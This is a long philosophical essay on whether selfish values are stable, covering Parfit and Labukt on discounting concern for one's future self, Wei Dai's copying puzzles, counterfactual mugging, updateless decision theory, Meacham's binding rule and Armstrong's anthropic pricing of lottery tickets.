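These preferences are stable, though they look reckless. Because Leo's concern always halves over a year, he gives any future year twice the weight of the year after it, however far away both are. His choice between two future benefits therefore doesn't reverse as the dates approach, so he is not dynamically inconsistent. At 70 he will wish he had saved, but he doesn't now want to restrict his later self's choices. A discount based on connectedness would be less regular. Parfit thinks connections weaken very little over a month and a great deal over forty years, and if people's concern declined unevenly like this, their preferences could reverse. The decline would also differ between people. *Temporal Integration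 and the Basis of Moral Equality* (Nulty, 2026) reports research showing that people vary significantly in how connected they feel across time.

### A body made of new matter

Psychological change seems too slow to justify halving one's concern every year. Labukt (2025), in *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, argues for an even faster decline, because the body keeps replacing its matter. The argument runs as follows:

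1. If a machine made a perfect copy of you out of new matter, you would have little or no selfish reason to care about the copy.
2. If so, you would have as little reason to care about the person who would exist after a machine had replaced all your molecules, one by one, in a tenth of a second.
3. If replacing all your molecules that fast would weaken your selfish reasons, so would replacing most of them.
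4. If replacing most of them that fast would weaken your selfish reasons, so does the ordinary replacement that goes on in your body.
5. So your selfish reasons to care about your own future weaken as your body replaces its matter.

To support the first step, Labukt imagines a demon who will scan you tomorrow without harming you and build your replica on Mars. You must choose whether he then tortures the replica for a month, or you for a week and a stranger for the rest of the month. He has made sure that only your selfish reasons could favour one option over the other. If you should care about the replica as you care about yourself, you should volunteer for the week. Labukt would let the replica suffer for the whole month.

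The second and fourth steps rest on doubts about drawing a line. If replacing a body all at once is disastrous but replacing it molecule by molecule is harmless, the change must become harmless at some size of piece, and no size seems a sensible candidate. Labukt makes the same argument about speed. In Labukt's example, a person catches one of two infections that speed up the replacement of molecules but cause no symptoms except hunger. One replaces half of the person's molecules every ten days and lasts twenty days, while the other replaces half every two days and lasts four. Both replace three quarters of the molecules, and Labukt can't see why anyone should desperately hope for the slower one.

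Most neurons last for most of a lifetime, but the molecules in them are replaced much sooner. One study found that human brain tissue replaced about 0.15% of its protein an hour, which means that half the protein is gone in about 20 days. Fats generally last longer, as do some proteins. Labukt estimates that the molecules that matter have a half-life of a few months at most, and finds it most plausible that selfish reasons weaken in proportion to the matter replaced. They would then become much weaker within months and negligible within years. With a half-life of four months, for instance, Leo's concern for his future welfare should fall much faster than by half every year. He should give his welfare a year from now one eighth of the weight he gives it today, and his welfare in ten years about a billionth.

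Parfit drew the opposite conclusion about replacement. *Parfit on Division* retells an example in which doctors can cure a woman's brain disease by replacing her whole brain with a healthy duplicate, or by replacing it piece by piece in a series of operations. Parfit could not believe that the choice of method was the difference between life and death. Labukt also thinks the method makes no difference. But Parfit starts from the thought that gradual replacement is harmless and infers that sudden replacement is too, while Labukt starts from the thought that sudden replacement is disastrous and infers that gradual replacement is also bad. Ruth's division can't settle the disagreement, because Lefty has half of Ruth's old brain as well as her memories.

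Most people are more confident that they have a selfish reason to look after their teeth than about any choice offered by a demon, so they can reasonably suspect that one of the premises is false, even if they can't tell which. Labukt replies that people have had no practice in thinking about a process they can't see, and may be biased in favour of how their bodies happen to work. He imagines creatures like us whose bodies never replace their matter. If they could choose a treatment that gave them a metabolism like ours and a healthier old age, they would probably worry that the people who enjoyed that old age wouldn't be the ones who had chosen the treatment. Labukt asks us to take seriously the possibility that they would be right to worry, but doesn't claim to have proved it.

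### How much selfishness is left?

For a selfish person, accepting Labukt's conclusion would be rather like learning that she had about a year to live. Ruth would still have a reason to give honest change and look in on her neighbour, because both would soon benefit her. But she would have almost no reason to pay towards the village school if she won't sell her house for twenty years. She could also stop dreading old age, because its miseries would matter to her as little as its pleasures.

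Labukt notes that people would still have indirect reasons to look after themselves. Each of us knows a lot about what our future self will need and is in a good position to provide it. This would matter to someone with a general reason to promote people's happiness, but not to Ruth. The only indirect reason that would apply to her is that people enjoy providing for their own future, because she would have that enjoyment now.

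Caring less about her future wouldn't make Ruth care more about other people, but it could weaken some of her motives for wronging them. Dufner gives the example of someone who could cheat a brother out of some household items that their parents will leave behind in a few decades. A selfish person who cares little about the distant future has only a weak motive to bother, so self-interest and morality conflict less sharply. But the same person also has less reason to worry about being caught in ten years' time.

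Psychological connection might do more to widen Ruth's concern. Dufner reports Brink's view that people who share beliefs, desires and intentions are connected in ways like those that connect the stages of a single life. If Ruth says she cares about herself at 70 because she will still have some of her current beliefs and plans, she has to explain why she doesn't care at all about a close friend who has picked up some of them too. She can reply that the friend has none of her memories, but that is a difference of degree, and it gets smaller the more she has forgotten by 70.

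Parfit thought we should still criticize people who ruin their own futures. He could no longer call every such act irrational, so he proposed calling great imprudence morally wrong, as it would be to impose the same risk on someone else. A boy who starts smoking, knowing that it may kill him painfully in fifty years, treats his future self much as he treats his friends' elderly parents. This criticism would mean nothing to Leo, who doesn't mind harming other people when he loses nothing by it. Ruth may want to be comfortable at 70 and save for it, but she can't criticize Leo much more effectively. If she tells him that he ought to care about an old man because of how that man will be connected to him, she is asking him to accept a kind of reason that might also apply to other people.

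## An egoist about to be copied: would a selfish agent change its own values?

Tonight, while Ruth sleeps, a machine will make a perfect copy of her. Tomorrow two women will wake up, Blue in a blue room and Green in a green one, each with Ruth's memories, character and selfish values. Blue will then choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two for Green.

Wei Dai proposed a similar choice in the comments on his post *Where do selfish values come from?*, as an easier case to accept than the post's original puzzle. Tonight, Ruth wants Blue to give the pleasure away. If Ruth cares equally about both women, as the case of brain division suggested she might, two units are better than one. If she instead thinks she will wake up as only one of them, with an even chance of being either, she can expect ½ × 1 = 0.5 units if Blue keeps the pleasure and ½ × 2 = 1 unit if Blue gives it away.

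But Blue will keep it, because by then she will know which woman she is, and she won't feel any of Green's pleasure. She would still take her one unit if Green stood to gain a thousand, even though Ruth would then be keener tonight for Green to get them.

So Ruth has a selfish reason to interfere with Blue before Blue exists. She could sign a contract under which Blue loses two units if Blue keeps the pleasure. Keeping it would then leave Blue one unit worse off than giving it away, so Blue would give it away for purely selfish reasons. But Ruth can't foresee every choice the two women will face, and changing what they want would be simpler. If she could make each of them care about the other as much as about herself, they would handle all such choices as Ruth would like.

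An agent usually has reason to keep its values because a later self with different values would pursue different things. Here, the same reason gives Ruth a motive to change hers. If she leaves "let me do well" as it is, Blue will try to make Blue do well, Green will try to make Green do well, and neither will pursue what Ruth wants tonight.

None of this is contradictory, because Blue can agree that Ruth had good reason to want the pleasure to go to Green and still hold that she herself has good reason to keep it. But Ruth's values are dynamically inconsistent, so they fail the test of stability. Ruth and Blue disagree about who should get the pleasure, much as the impatient person in the LessWrong example disagrees with her later self about when she should get some money.

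The disagreement also depends on how Ruth thinks of the copying. Suppose she thinks only the woman with her original body will be her. If that body will be in the blue room, she wants Blue to keep the pleasure, and Blue will want the same. If it will be in the green room, she has an even stronger motive to bind Blue, whom she regards as a stranger with her memories.

### Three ways to build a selfish agent

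Dai wanted to know what kind of decision procedure could make someone selfish. He described three designs:

- A *perception-based* agent values its own perceptions, such as feelings of pleasure. Dai's example is AIXI, an idealized learning agent that no real computer could run.
- A *fixed-description* agent values what happens to one individual in the world. Its utility function contains a detailed description of that individual from the start and never changes.
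- A *narrowing* agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

If Ruth is perception-based, Blue keeps the pleasure, because Green's pleasure is not among her perceptions. If Ruth is a narrowing agent, Blue and Green still care about each other when they wake, before they open their eyes, because they have observed the same things. Once Blue sees blue walls, she stops caring about the woman who sees green ones and keeps the pleasure.

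A fixed description gives a different result. If it describes Ruth as she is tonight, it fits both women equally well, so Blue gives the pleasure away. If it also mentions the blue room, Blue keeps the pleasure, and Green wants her to keep it too. Either way, Ruth and both women agree, so none of them has a motive to bind another.

Dai thought people couldn't have this stable design, at least to begin with, because babies aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. A reader of the post replied that a brain doesn't need such a description because it can point to the person it belongs to, much as a number stored in a computer can point to a place in one of its files. The number identifies the right data without describing them, as long as it stays in the same computer.

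That account fits ordinary selfishness well, and it also explains why copying causes trouble. If you move the number to another computer, it points to different data. Likewise, when the machine copies Ruth, it copies the pointer in her brain, and Green's pointer picks out Green. A description written tonight would still pick out the same people tomorrow, but it would change "let me do well" into "let Ruth do well", a goal a robot bodyguard could also have.

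### The counterfactual mugging

The puzzle in Dai's post comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) and involves no copying. A being called Omega, which predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid it $100 on tails. On tails, it asks you for the $100. You first hear about the game when Omega tells you the coin has landed tails. You will never meet Omega again, and paying will bring you nothing.

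Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth:

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

A policy of refusing was worth nothing, since Omega neither takes money from people who would refuse nor gives them any. If Ruth had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to give someone else $1,000 if she didn't pay, but Nesov's version gives her no chance to do so. He also asks readers to suppose that the coin would land tails in nearly every version of the universe, so she can't take comfort in another Ruth having received the $10,000.

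A perception-based Ruth refuses to pay. Some readers of Dai's post doubted that AIXI could face this problem, since it can't represent itself as part of the world it is predicting. Dai answered with a simpler agent that considers only two possibilities, heads and tails, each with a probability of one half. When the agent learns that the coin landed tails, it raises the probability of tails to 1, so paying would only lose it $100.

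A narrowing Ruth also refuses, but for a different reason. Once she has seen tails, she no longer cares about the Ruth who would have seen heads and collected the money.

Before the toss, both agents would have wanted to be different. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* makes a similar point about a causal reasoner who expects to play games like this one, in which the predictions have not yet been made. Such a reasoner will make itself updateless, and so will pay. A fixed-description agent that is already updateless has no need to change. Its description fits Ruth whichever way the coin lands, and it follows the policy that had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss.

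One of Nesov's readers suggested an everyday version of his puzzle. A company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and when its van reaches your street, only two tickets are left, one of which must win. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. The ticket has an expected value of $5,000 when he buys it, but it loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him. But you have an ordinary selfish reason to pay, because you may want more favours from Bob. He might also have given you the prize even if you were the sort of person who wouldn't have repaid him. Nesov's puzzle removes both features, which is why paying Omega seems so much stranger.

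Another reader imagined a second predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose Ruth will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise play Omega's game. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. She does better as a payer only if *p* is below about 0.33. Becoming a payer is therefore not an improvement in every possible world, and Ruth's motive to change depends on which predictor she expects to meet.

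### Is selfishness to blame?

Suppose Omega plays the same game with someone completely unselfish, who would give any winnings to famine relief. After tails, paying means $100 less for hungry people and can't bring back the $10,000 they might have had. If she chooses what looks best given everything she now knows, she refuses too, though before the toss she would have wanted to be someone who pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* makes the related point that choices over time can serve a person's own long-term concerns very badly, whether or not those concerns are selfish.

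The mugging is therefore a test of how people decide. The choice between Blue and Green is a better test of selfishness, because two unselfish copies would pass it without any help. Blue would give the pleasure away simply because two units are more than one. Here is how the different agents fare:

| Agent | Blue's choice | Pays Omega on tails? | Wants to change in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perception-based** | Keeps 1 | No | Yes |
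| **Narrowing** | Keeps 1 | No | Yes |
| **Fixed description of Ruth as she is tonight, updateless** | Gives 2 | Yes | No |
| **Unselfish, but updates on what it sees** | Gives 2 | No | Yes, in how it decides |
| **Unselfish and updateless** | Gives 2 | Yes | No |

An unselfish agent that wants to change can keep its values and change only how it makes decisions. A perception-based Ruth can't solve all her problems that way. She might learn to follow policies that looked best in advance, and so pay Omega. But if she wakes up as Blue and follows the policy that would have been best for Blue, she will keep the pleasure. To give it away, she has to follow the policy that looked best for Ruth last night.

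### Freeze or rewind?

A machine built on the unstable narrowing design would judge possible changes to its values by the values it has now. By those values, further narrowing would make things worse, so it would freeze them. It would then be a fixed-description agent that goes on caring about whoever it cares about now.

The result depends on when the agent freezes its values. If Ruth freezes hers tonight, both women will always care about each other. If she waits until they have opened their eyes, Blue and Green will each freeze a concern only for herself. Their values will then be stable but permanently in conflict.

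Dai thought people might see the matter differently, because they ask whether their values and decision theory are the right ones. A narrowing Ruth might decide that it was a mistake to stop caring about people just because they had seen different things. She would then want to restore the values she had before the mistake. If she restored the ones she had before her first observation, she would care about everyone and no longer be selfish.

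She could also change nothing and accept the losses. Dai suggested that people might justify this by saying they value making decisions in a way that isn't too alien. He didn't choose between these options in the post, and in a 2024 discussion he wrote that he was still in much the same position.

That discussion was about a post by Anthony DiGiovanni, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), which defends a form of evidential decision theory that takes account of information about who and where one is. Dai imagined that DiGiovanni isn't yet convinced by updateless reasoning, but resolves that if he ever is, he will follow the policies that look best from his point of view today. Once convinced, he might reflect that at 15 he would have made the same resolution if he had known about the subject. He didn't make it only by accident, so he might as well act as if he had. Dai could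 see nothing to stop him from doing this. He could then apply the same reasoning to an even younger self.

DiGiovanni replied that he saw no mistake to correct from his current point of view, though a hypothetical earlier self would. Another reader asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to be able to set their values for life. People usually think of growing up as finding out what they should care about. Returning to earlier values makes sense only if they were better, and someone who already believes that caring about everyone is better doesn't need an argument from stability.

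Dai's wording makes rewinding look more promising than it is. He assumed that a narrowing agent starts out caring about everyone, but only "for concreteness", and the design doesn't require it. Ruth might have started out caring about nobody, or about the people who fed her, and become selfish by adding concern for herself.

One reader of his post sketched how this might happen in childhood. An infant first has to form the concept of a person, a being with both a body and a mind, before it can apply that concept to itself and to others. It then learns to care about both, but at different rates. How fast it comes to care about others depends on how strongly it feels their emotions, and since people usually feel other people's emotions less than their own, they end up somewhat selfish. If this is right, a Ruth who rewound her values to before her first observation would not find concern for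 everyone, because as a newborn she had no idea that there were any people to care about.

An evolutionary explanation doesn't help either. Another reader imagined a population of agents with random preferences, each able to raise or lower its own chances of survival or anyone else's. After a few generations, the survivors would be agents that helped themselves, along with a few small groups whose members helped one another. These groups would tend to break up when a member died or when agents made mistakes about whom they were helping. The model deliberately leaves out kinship, so it reveals little about real families, but it shows that selfish values can develop from a starting point neither selfish nor impartial. Dai accepted that if people are selfish, evolution made them so. He was asking what that selfishness consists of, and what people should do about it once they notice that it is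 unstable.

### Values that would last

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies which agents would keep their own properties over time. Its main concern is whether an advanced AI system would preserve its safeguards, but its theorems are about updateless agents in the abstract and rest on some strong assumptions. The paper treats an agent as a series of moments, each with one decision to make. An earlier moment *trusts* a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later moment, given the opportunity. A set of properties *tiles* if earlier moments trust later ones, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor. Causal decision theory does not tile in Newcomb's problem.

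For an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once, the proof that it has no motive to modify itself is short:

1. Take any policy that involves the agent modifying itself.
2. Some other policy produces exactly the same outward behaviour without any modification.
3. Assume that the world is *fair*, meaning that how well a policy does depends only on the behaviour it produces.
4. The two policies are then worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

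The agent has to choose its whole policy at once because an agent that chooses one response at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks Ruth to press a red or a green button, erases her memory of pressing it, then tells her it is her second turn and asks again. She knows she will get $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If she is 90% sure that she pressed red the first time, she expects $4.50 on average from pressing red again and only $1 from pressing green. She could end up with $5 when pressing green both times would have earned her $10, even though both turns benefit the same person.

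None of these steps depends on what the agent wants, so a selfish agent can be as stable as an unselfish one. However, the proof assumes that the agent has a single utility function that stays the same whatever it observes. A fixed-description agent meets this condition, but Ruth doesn't if "me" means Blue to one of her successors and Green to the other. Demski and colleagues compare the updateless agent to a utilitarian whose population consists of its own possible selves, since it accepts a loss to one of them for a larger gain to another. Blue refuses to accept a loss for Green's benefit, even if Green would gain more than Blue lost.

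The assumption of fairness also excludes people like Kate, Parfit's overworked writer. If Kate didn't care about her books, she might force herself to keep the same hours and write the same books, but she would be miserable. Kate's welfare depends on her motives as well as her behaviour, so she could have a selfish reason to change her values even if she were updateless and nobody ever copied her.

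Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, thinks copies can settle their differences. In her view, it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, and irrational not to. She compares the conflict between copies to the conflict between an impatient person's present and later selves. Humans may have both kinds of conflict, but she expects rational agents to resolve them through a kind of internal negotiation and become fully coherent.

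This is good advice for Ruth tonight, because she doesn't know which woman she will be, if either, and the commitment raises what she can expect to get. It is less clear why Blue should join in if Ruth never made the commitment. Once both women have opened their eyes, their interests differ. Only Blue has a choice to make, so Green has nothing to offer her in return for giving way.

Suppose Ruth does commit, and makes each woman care about the other for the other's sake. By the usual definition, Blue and Green will then be altruists, though only towards each other, and Ruth will have made them so for selfish reasons. The argument supports concern only for the people Ruth expects to wake up as, so it gives Blue and Green no reason to care about Sam.

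### Does Blue have to agree with Ruth?

People's values change all the time, and it isn't obvious that a rational person must want what an earlier self would have wanted her to want. So Ruth's values may not be defective just because she would want to change them, though most people would say they are.

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a similar demand on decision theories, that they should be *self-recommending*. A theory is self-recommending if someone who used it to choose among all possible ways of deciding would choose that theory. Meacham considers this a good feature but doesn't expect it in every case. In his example, someone who values only the happiness of sentient beings expects to value only money one day. By her present values, it would be best to go on promoting happiness, so her decision theory won't favour the choices it will later lead her to make.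 The theory isn't at fault, because the mismatch comes from the change in her values.

Blue seems to be in the same position. She decides as Ruth does, but she wants pleasure for a different person, or at least for fewer people. On Meacham's account, Ruth's wish to bind Blue is no evidence against the decision theory they both use. But this doesn't defend their values, since the change in values causes the conflict.

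Meacham judges an agent more harshly when its values stay the same. He discusses a case that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. The first piece is worth half a unit to her, the next a quarter, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden and she will lose 10 units. No single piece changes whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she always does better to take it. She eats the whole apple, worth 1 unit, and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had eaten nothing.

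Arntzenius and his co-authors said the problem isn't the theory that leads Eve to do this, because she would have been fine if she could have bound herself to stop. Meacham thinks an Eve who can bind herself is in a different situation, because she has options the original Eve lacks. On his view, her success is no defense of the theory in the original case.

He offers a rule that doesn't require any power to bind oneself. A person should do whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start. The rule ranks each complete strategy *S*, which covers every decision she might face, by this formula:

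value of *S* = Σ *c*₀(*w* if *S*) × *u*₀(*w*)

Here *w* ranges over the ways the world might be, *c*₀ is how probable she found each of them at the start, and *u*₀ is how much she valued each at the start. If the start is tonight, Blue should give the pleasure away. But Meacham also considers taking "initial" literally, as the first beliefs the person ever had. If *u*₀ is likewise the first set of values she ever had, the rule makes Blue's decision depend on what she believed and valued as a newborn, and the problem with rewinding returns.

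Meacham also gives a version that combines the person's best estimate of her initial beliefs with her *current* values. On this version, Ruth pays Omega after tails, provided she still values the money she would have received on heads. But Blue keeps the pleasure, because she currently gives no weight to Green. So someone can accept Meacham's case against ordinary decision theory and still let Blue be selfish. Meacham doesn't claim that either version must be right, and he admits that both have odd results. For example, an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at a bar if she didn't drink should go to the bar, even though she expects to drink when she gets there.

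*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* takes the opposite side. DiGiovanni agrees that someone who has the chance to commit to paying Omega should take it. But he doesn't see why someone who first hears of the game after the coin has landed should act as if it hadn't, since the world in which it landed heads doesn't exist. A choice can be part of a policy that would have looked bad in advance without being a mistake now, because a person can choose only among the acts open to her when she decides. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Brian Hedden, who defends "time-slice rationality", the view that what it is rational for someone to do at a given time depends on her state of mind at that time. He also concedes that he can't refute someone who takes it as a basic principle that people should follow the policy that looked best in advance.

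Dai objected that people will often want to bind a later self without knowing exactly what it should do, perhaps because the later self will be better informed. The natural solution is to become updateless and give up values that depend on "I". If many agents do this, most agents who ever exist will descend from ones that did. Dai found it strange that the correct way of reasoning would be one that hardly anybody uses. DiGiovanni did not find this strange, because those agents, unlike him, had been bound by their predecessors.

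If he is right, Blue does nothing irrational when she keeps the pleasure, even though Ruth would have strongly preferred to prevent it. But his view gives Ruth no reason to leave Blue free to keep it. Ruth can still commit tonight, and by her own selfish values she should. Someone who never expects to be copied, or to meet anything like Omega, has no such reason to change her values.

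## A lottery ticket for people who may be copies: what does selfishness recommend?

Before the machine copied her, Ruth could say which outcome she wanted and sign a contract to get it. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's incubator case, nobody exists before the copying. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one woman in a cell, and if it lands tails, it creates two identical women in separate, identical cells. Every woman it creates is purely selfish and knows how the machine works, but she can't tell how the coin landed or whether anyone else exists. Each woman can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay for it?

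If every cent is worth the same to her, it seems she should pay up to the probability of tails, but philosophers disagree about what that is. "Halfers" say it is ½, because at least one woman would exist however the coin landed, so she learns nothing about the coin from finding that she exists. "Thirders" say it is ⅔, because she could be the heads woman or either of the two tails women, and these three possibilities are equally likely. The same dispute arises in the better-known Sleeping Beauty problem, where experimenters wake one sleeper either once or twice and make her forget the first waking.

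Counting correct guesses doesn't settle the question. If the machine runs a million times and every woman guesses tails, about two thirds of the women will be right, but in only about half of the runs.

Betting results don't settle the question for selfish people either. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), on beliefs about who, where and when one is, shows that when payoffs add up, a thirder who reasons causally always maximizes her overall expected payout, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. That payout is the sum of what she wins each time she wakes, which matters to a sleeper who keeps all her winnings in one bank account. Two selfish women in separate cells have no shared account, so neither has a selfish reason to care about the sum.

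### Paying for the total or the average

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, takes no position on the probability and asks what the buyers want. Suppose for the moment that the women are unselfish, and each wants the total winnings of everyone the machine creates to be as large as possible. They are identical and will choose alike, so either they all buy at price *x* or none of them does. If they buy, the expected total is:

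½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

This is positive if *x* is below ⅔, so they should pay up to about 67 cents. Now suppose each woman wants the *average* winnings to be as large as possible. Two women who each win 1 − *x* have an average of 1 − *x*, so the factor of 2 disappears:

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*

These women should pay up to 50 cents. At 60 cents, buying raises the expected total by 10 cents and lowers the expected average by 10 cents. The two kinds of buyer can therefore make opposite choices even if they agree that the coin is fair and agree about everything that might happen.

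The second price also depends on whose winnings go into the average. If the world contains ten bystanders who never buy a ticket, and the women include them in the average, the most they should pay rises to about 65 cents. It approaches 67 cents as the number of bystanders grows.

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* generalizes this way of calculating. An agent uses the ordinary probabilities, such as ½ for a fair coin, works out how her decision is linked to other people's, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility given those links. The links must be self-confirming, meaning that they come true if everyone concerned believes in them. "We will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "We will choose differently" is not, because two identical women who both believed it would reason from it in the same way and choose alike.

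The method never uses the probability of being a particular woman, and Armstrong argues that people's choices may not reveal it. A halfer who wants the largest total and thinks of herself as choosing for both tails women pays up to 67 cents, by the first calculation. A thirder who also wants the largest total but thinks she controls only her own purchase values the purchase at ⅓ × (−*x*) + ⅔ × (1 − *x*) = ⅔ − *x*, so she also pays up to 67 cents. They disagree about the probability of tails but buy the same tickets. On Armstrong's view, the right price depends on how the women value one another.

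### The argument for 50 cents

Anthropic decision theory handles the unselfish women easily because they all want the same thing, so they can choose as if one person controlled them all. Selfish women want different things, so Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, finds their price by comparing them with women who value the average. A buyer of either kind gets −*x* on heads and 1 − *x* on tails. The selfish woman's choice is linked to her copy's, but she doesn't care what her copy wins. The coin, the people and the options are also the same in both cases. Armstrong adds the principle that agents whose situations match in these ways should choose alike, so selfish women should pay up to 50 cents.

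A reader called Manfred objected that the principle could be made to give a different price by putting the same three possible women in three different worlds. Suppose a second coin toss ensures that no two women ever exist together. Heads followed by heads produces one woman, heads followed by tails produces nobody, and tails followed by either result produces one woman. Each buyer still loses *x* on heads and gains 1 − *x* on tails, but someone who values the average now gets:

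¼ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − 3*x*/4

That supports a price of up to 67 cents. Armstrong responded by restricting the principle to situations with the same possible worlds and the same number of people in each. Manfred's example then no longer counts against the principle, but the restriction implies that a selfish woman should pay up to 50 cents if the two tails women would share a world, and up to 67 cents if they would live in different worlds. It is hard to see why the other woman's location should affect the price if the buyer cares nothing about her.

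### A buyer who knows more

Wei Dai, whose puzzle about copies raised the question of stable selfish values, asked what happens when a buyer learns which cell she is in. Suppose the heads woman always goes into cell 1, and the ticket now pays $1 on *heads*. Before a woman knows her cell, she can consider committing to buy if she turns out to be in cell 1. On heads she would gain 1 − *x*. On tails there is an even chance that she is in cell 2 and pays nothing, so her expected loss is *x*/2. She would therefore commit to paying up to 67 cents. But Armstrong conceded that once she knows she is in cell 1, she bears the full loss on tails and will pay at most 50 cents. At a price of 60 cents, she would want to commit to buying but would later refuse. *Where do selfish values come from?* found the same kind of instability in people about to be copied.

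Dai then tried the rule on people who are not copies. Someone pulls 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, tells 99 of them how it landed, and tells the remaining one the opposite. You are one of the 100, and you are told "heads". How much should you pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads?

Intuitively, you should pay up to 99 cents. But suppose you act as if you valued the average gain among the people who might be you, which means everyone who heard "heads". If the coin landed heads, those people gain 1 − *x* each. If it landed tails, the only person who heard "heads" loses *x*. Your expected gain is ½ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x*, so you should pay no more than 50 cents, as if you had heard nothing. Dai pointed out that such a buyer would never change her bets unless the evidence completely ruled out one of the possible worlds. She would never change them in an infinite universe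 where everything happens somewhere.

Armstrong answered that the average should cover all 100 people:

½ × [99(1 − *x*) − *x*] / 100

This is positive up to 99 cents. But Dai noticed that if you average over everyone in the cell 1 case, the price there becomes 67 cents instead of 50. Armstrong had averaged over everyone in one case but only over the possible buyers in the other. He then suggested that anyone who uses the smaller group must also account for people being much more likely to hear "heads" if the coin landed heads.

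That works for the people from the street because they all existed before the toss, and each could have worked out in advance that they had a 99% chance of hearing the truth. The incubator's women have no earlier point of view from which to make a similar calculation, though another critic of Armstrong's price tried to supply one.

### An observer in each cell

Imagine that each of the two cells already contains a gnome when the machine tosses the coin. On heads, the machine is equally likely to put the single woman in either cell. Each gnome wants only that the woman who appears in its own cell should do well. If nobody appears there, it doesn't care what happens. Before the toss, a gnome faces three possibilities:

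- With probability ¼, the coin lands heads and the gnome's cell stays empty, which is worth 0 to it.
- With probability ¼, the coin lands heads and a woman appears in the gnome's cell. If she buys, she loses *x*.
- With probability ½, the coin lands tails and a woman appears in each cell. If the gnome's woman buys, she gains 1 − *x*.

So the gnome values her buying at:

¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − 3*x*/4

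The gnome wants her to pay up to 67 cents, and it still wants this after she appears, because the probability of tails is then ½ ÷ (½ + ¼) = ⅔. Thirders and halfers can agree on this figure because the gnome was certain to exist. The woman wants for herself just what the gnome wants for her, and she knows nothing that it doesn't, so it seems she should take its advice.

Armstrong suspected that the gnome in the empty cell was influencing the answer. If that gnome hated the woman next door instead of being indifferent to her, a gnome deciding before the toss would recommend any price below $1. On heads, the chance that it would enjoy the other woman's loss would exactly cancel the chance that its own woman would lose, leaving only the gain on tails.

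The argument's defenders replied that the empty-cell gnome has to be indifferent, because it stands in for a selfish woman in a world where she doesn't exist, and she doesn't care what happens there. This reply makes the gnomes unnecessary. We can call the two women who might exist Ann and Beth. Ann can reason that if the coin landed heads, the machine might have made Beth instead of her, and that she doesn't care what Beth would have paid. Her calculation is then the same as the gnome's.

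### Two ways to care only about yourself

Armstrong accepted this calculation but denied that every selfish woman has to use it. In a later version of his paper, Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A *physically* selfish Ann cares only about Ann. A *psychologically* selfish Ann also cares only about Ann if both women exist, but if only one of them exists, she cares about that one, whichever it is. The values below assume that the women buy:

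| World | Probability | Values the total | Values the average | Physically selfish Ann | Psychologically selfish Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads, Ann exists** | ¼ | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| **Heads, Beth exists** | ¼ | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| **Tails, both exist** | ½ | 2(1 − *x*) | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| **Highest price** | | ⅔ | ½ | ⅔ | ½ |

The two selfish columns differ only in the second row, where Ann doesn't exist. The physically selfish numbers have exactly half the expected value of the numbers for the total, so both give the same price. Armstrong's original equivalence still holds, but only for psychological selfishness.

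A psychologically selfish Ann cares about Beth only when Ann herself isn't there, which seems strange. Her defenders can appeal to Robert Nozick's idea that the person who counts as you is whoever continues you most closely. If you learned that your friend was a perfect copy, and that the original had never existed, you would probably treat your friend just as you did before. A physically selfish Ann, by contrast, needs there to be a difference between the machine making her and the machine making Beth. The two women would have identical bodies and thoughts, and neither has a past, so it isn't clear what could differ except their names.

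Another objection to the 50-cent price supposes that the woman is about to learn her name, and that this will change what she cares about. If she learns that she is Ann, she will stop caring about the world that contains only Beth, and her price will rise to 67 cents. It will rise in the same way if she learns that she is Beth. She knows that she will soon be willing to pay 60 cents either way, so it looks foolish to refuse that price now. But if a psychologically selfish woman keeps the values in the table and follows the policy that looks best from before the toss, her price is still 50 cents after she learns her name.

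The gap between the prices can be much bigger than 17 cents. Suppose the machine makes a million women on tails, and on heads makes one of the same million at random. A psychologically selfish woman still pays up to 50 cents, but a physically selfish woman pays up to 1,000,000/1,000,001 of a dollar. She bets as if she were almost certain that the coin had landed tails, though she doesn't have to believe that it did. If it landed heads, she would have only a one-in-a-million chance of existing, so she gives almost no weight to that outcome.

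### Half concern, half hostility

Armstrong also tried to build selfishness out of two attitudes to the other copy. One woman values the total, so she wants her copy to win as much as she wants to win herself. A second is hostile and wants her copy to lose. On tails both copies win the same amount, so the hostile woman's pleasure in her own winnings exactly cancels her displeasure at her copy's. She can only lose by buying, and won't pay anything. An even mixture of the two attitudes gives:

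½ × (1 − 3*x*/2) + ½ × (−*x*/2) = ½ − *x*

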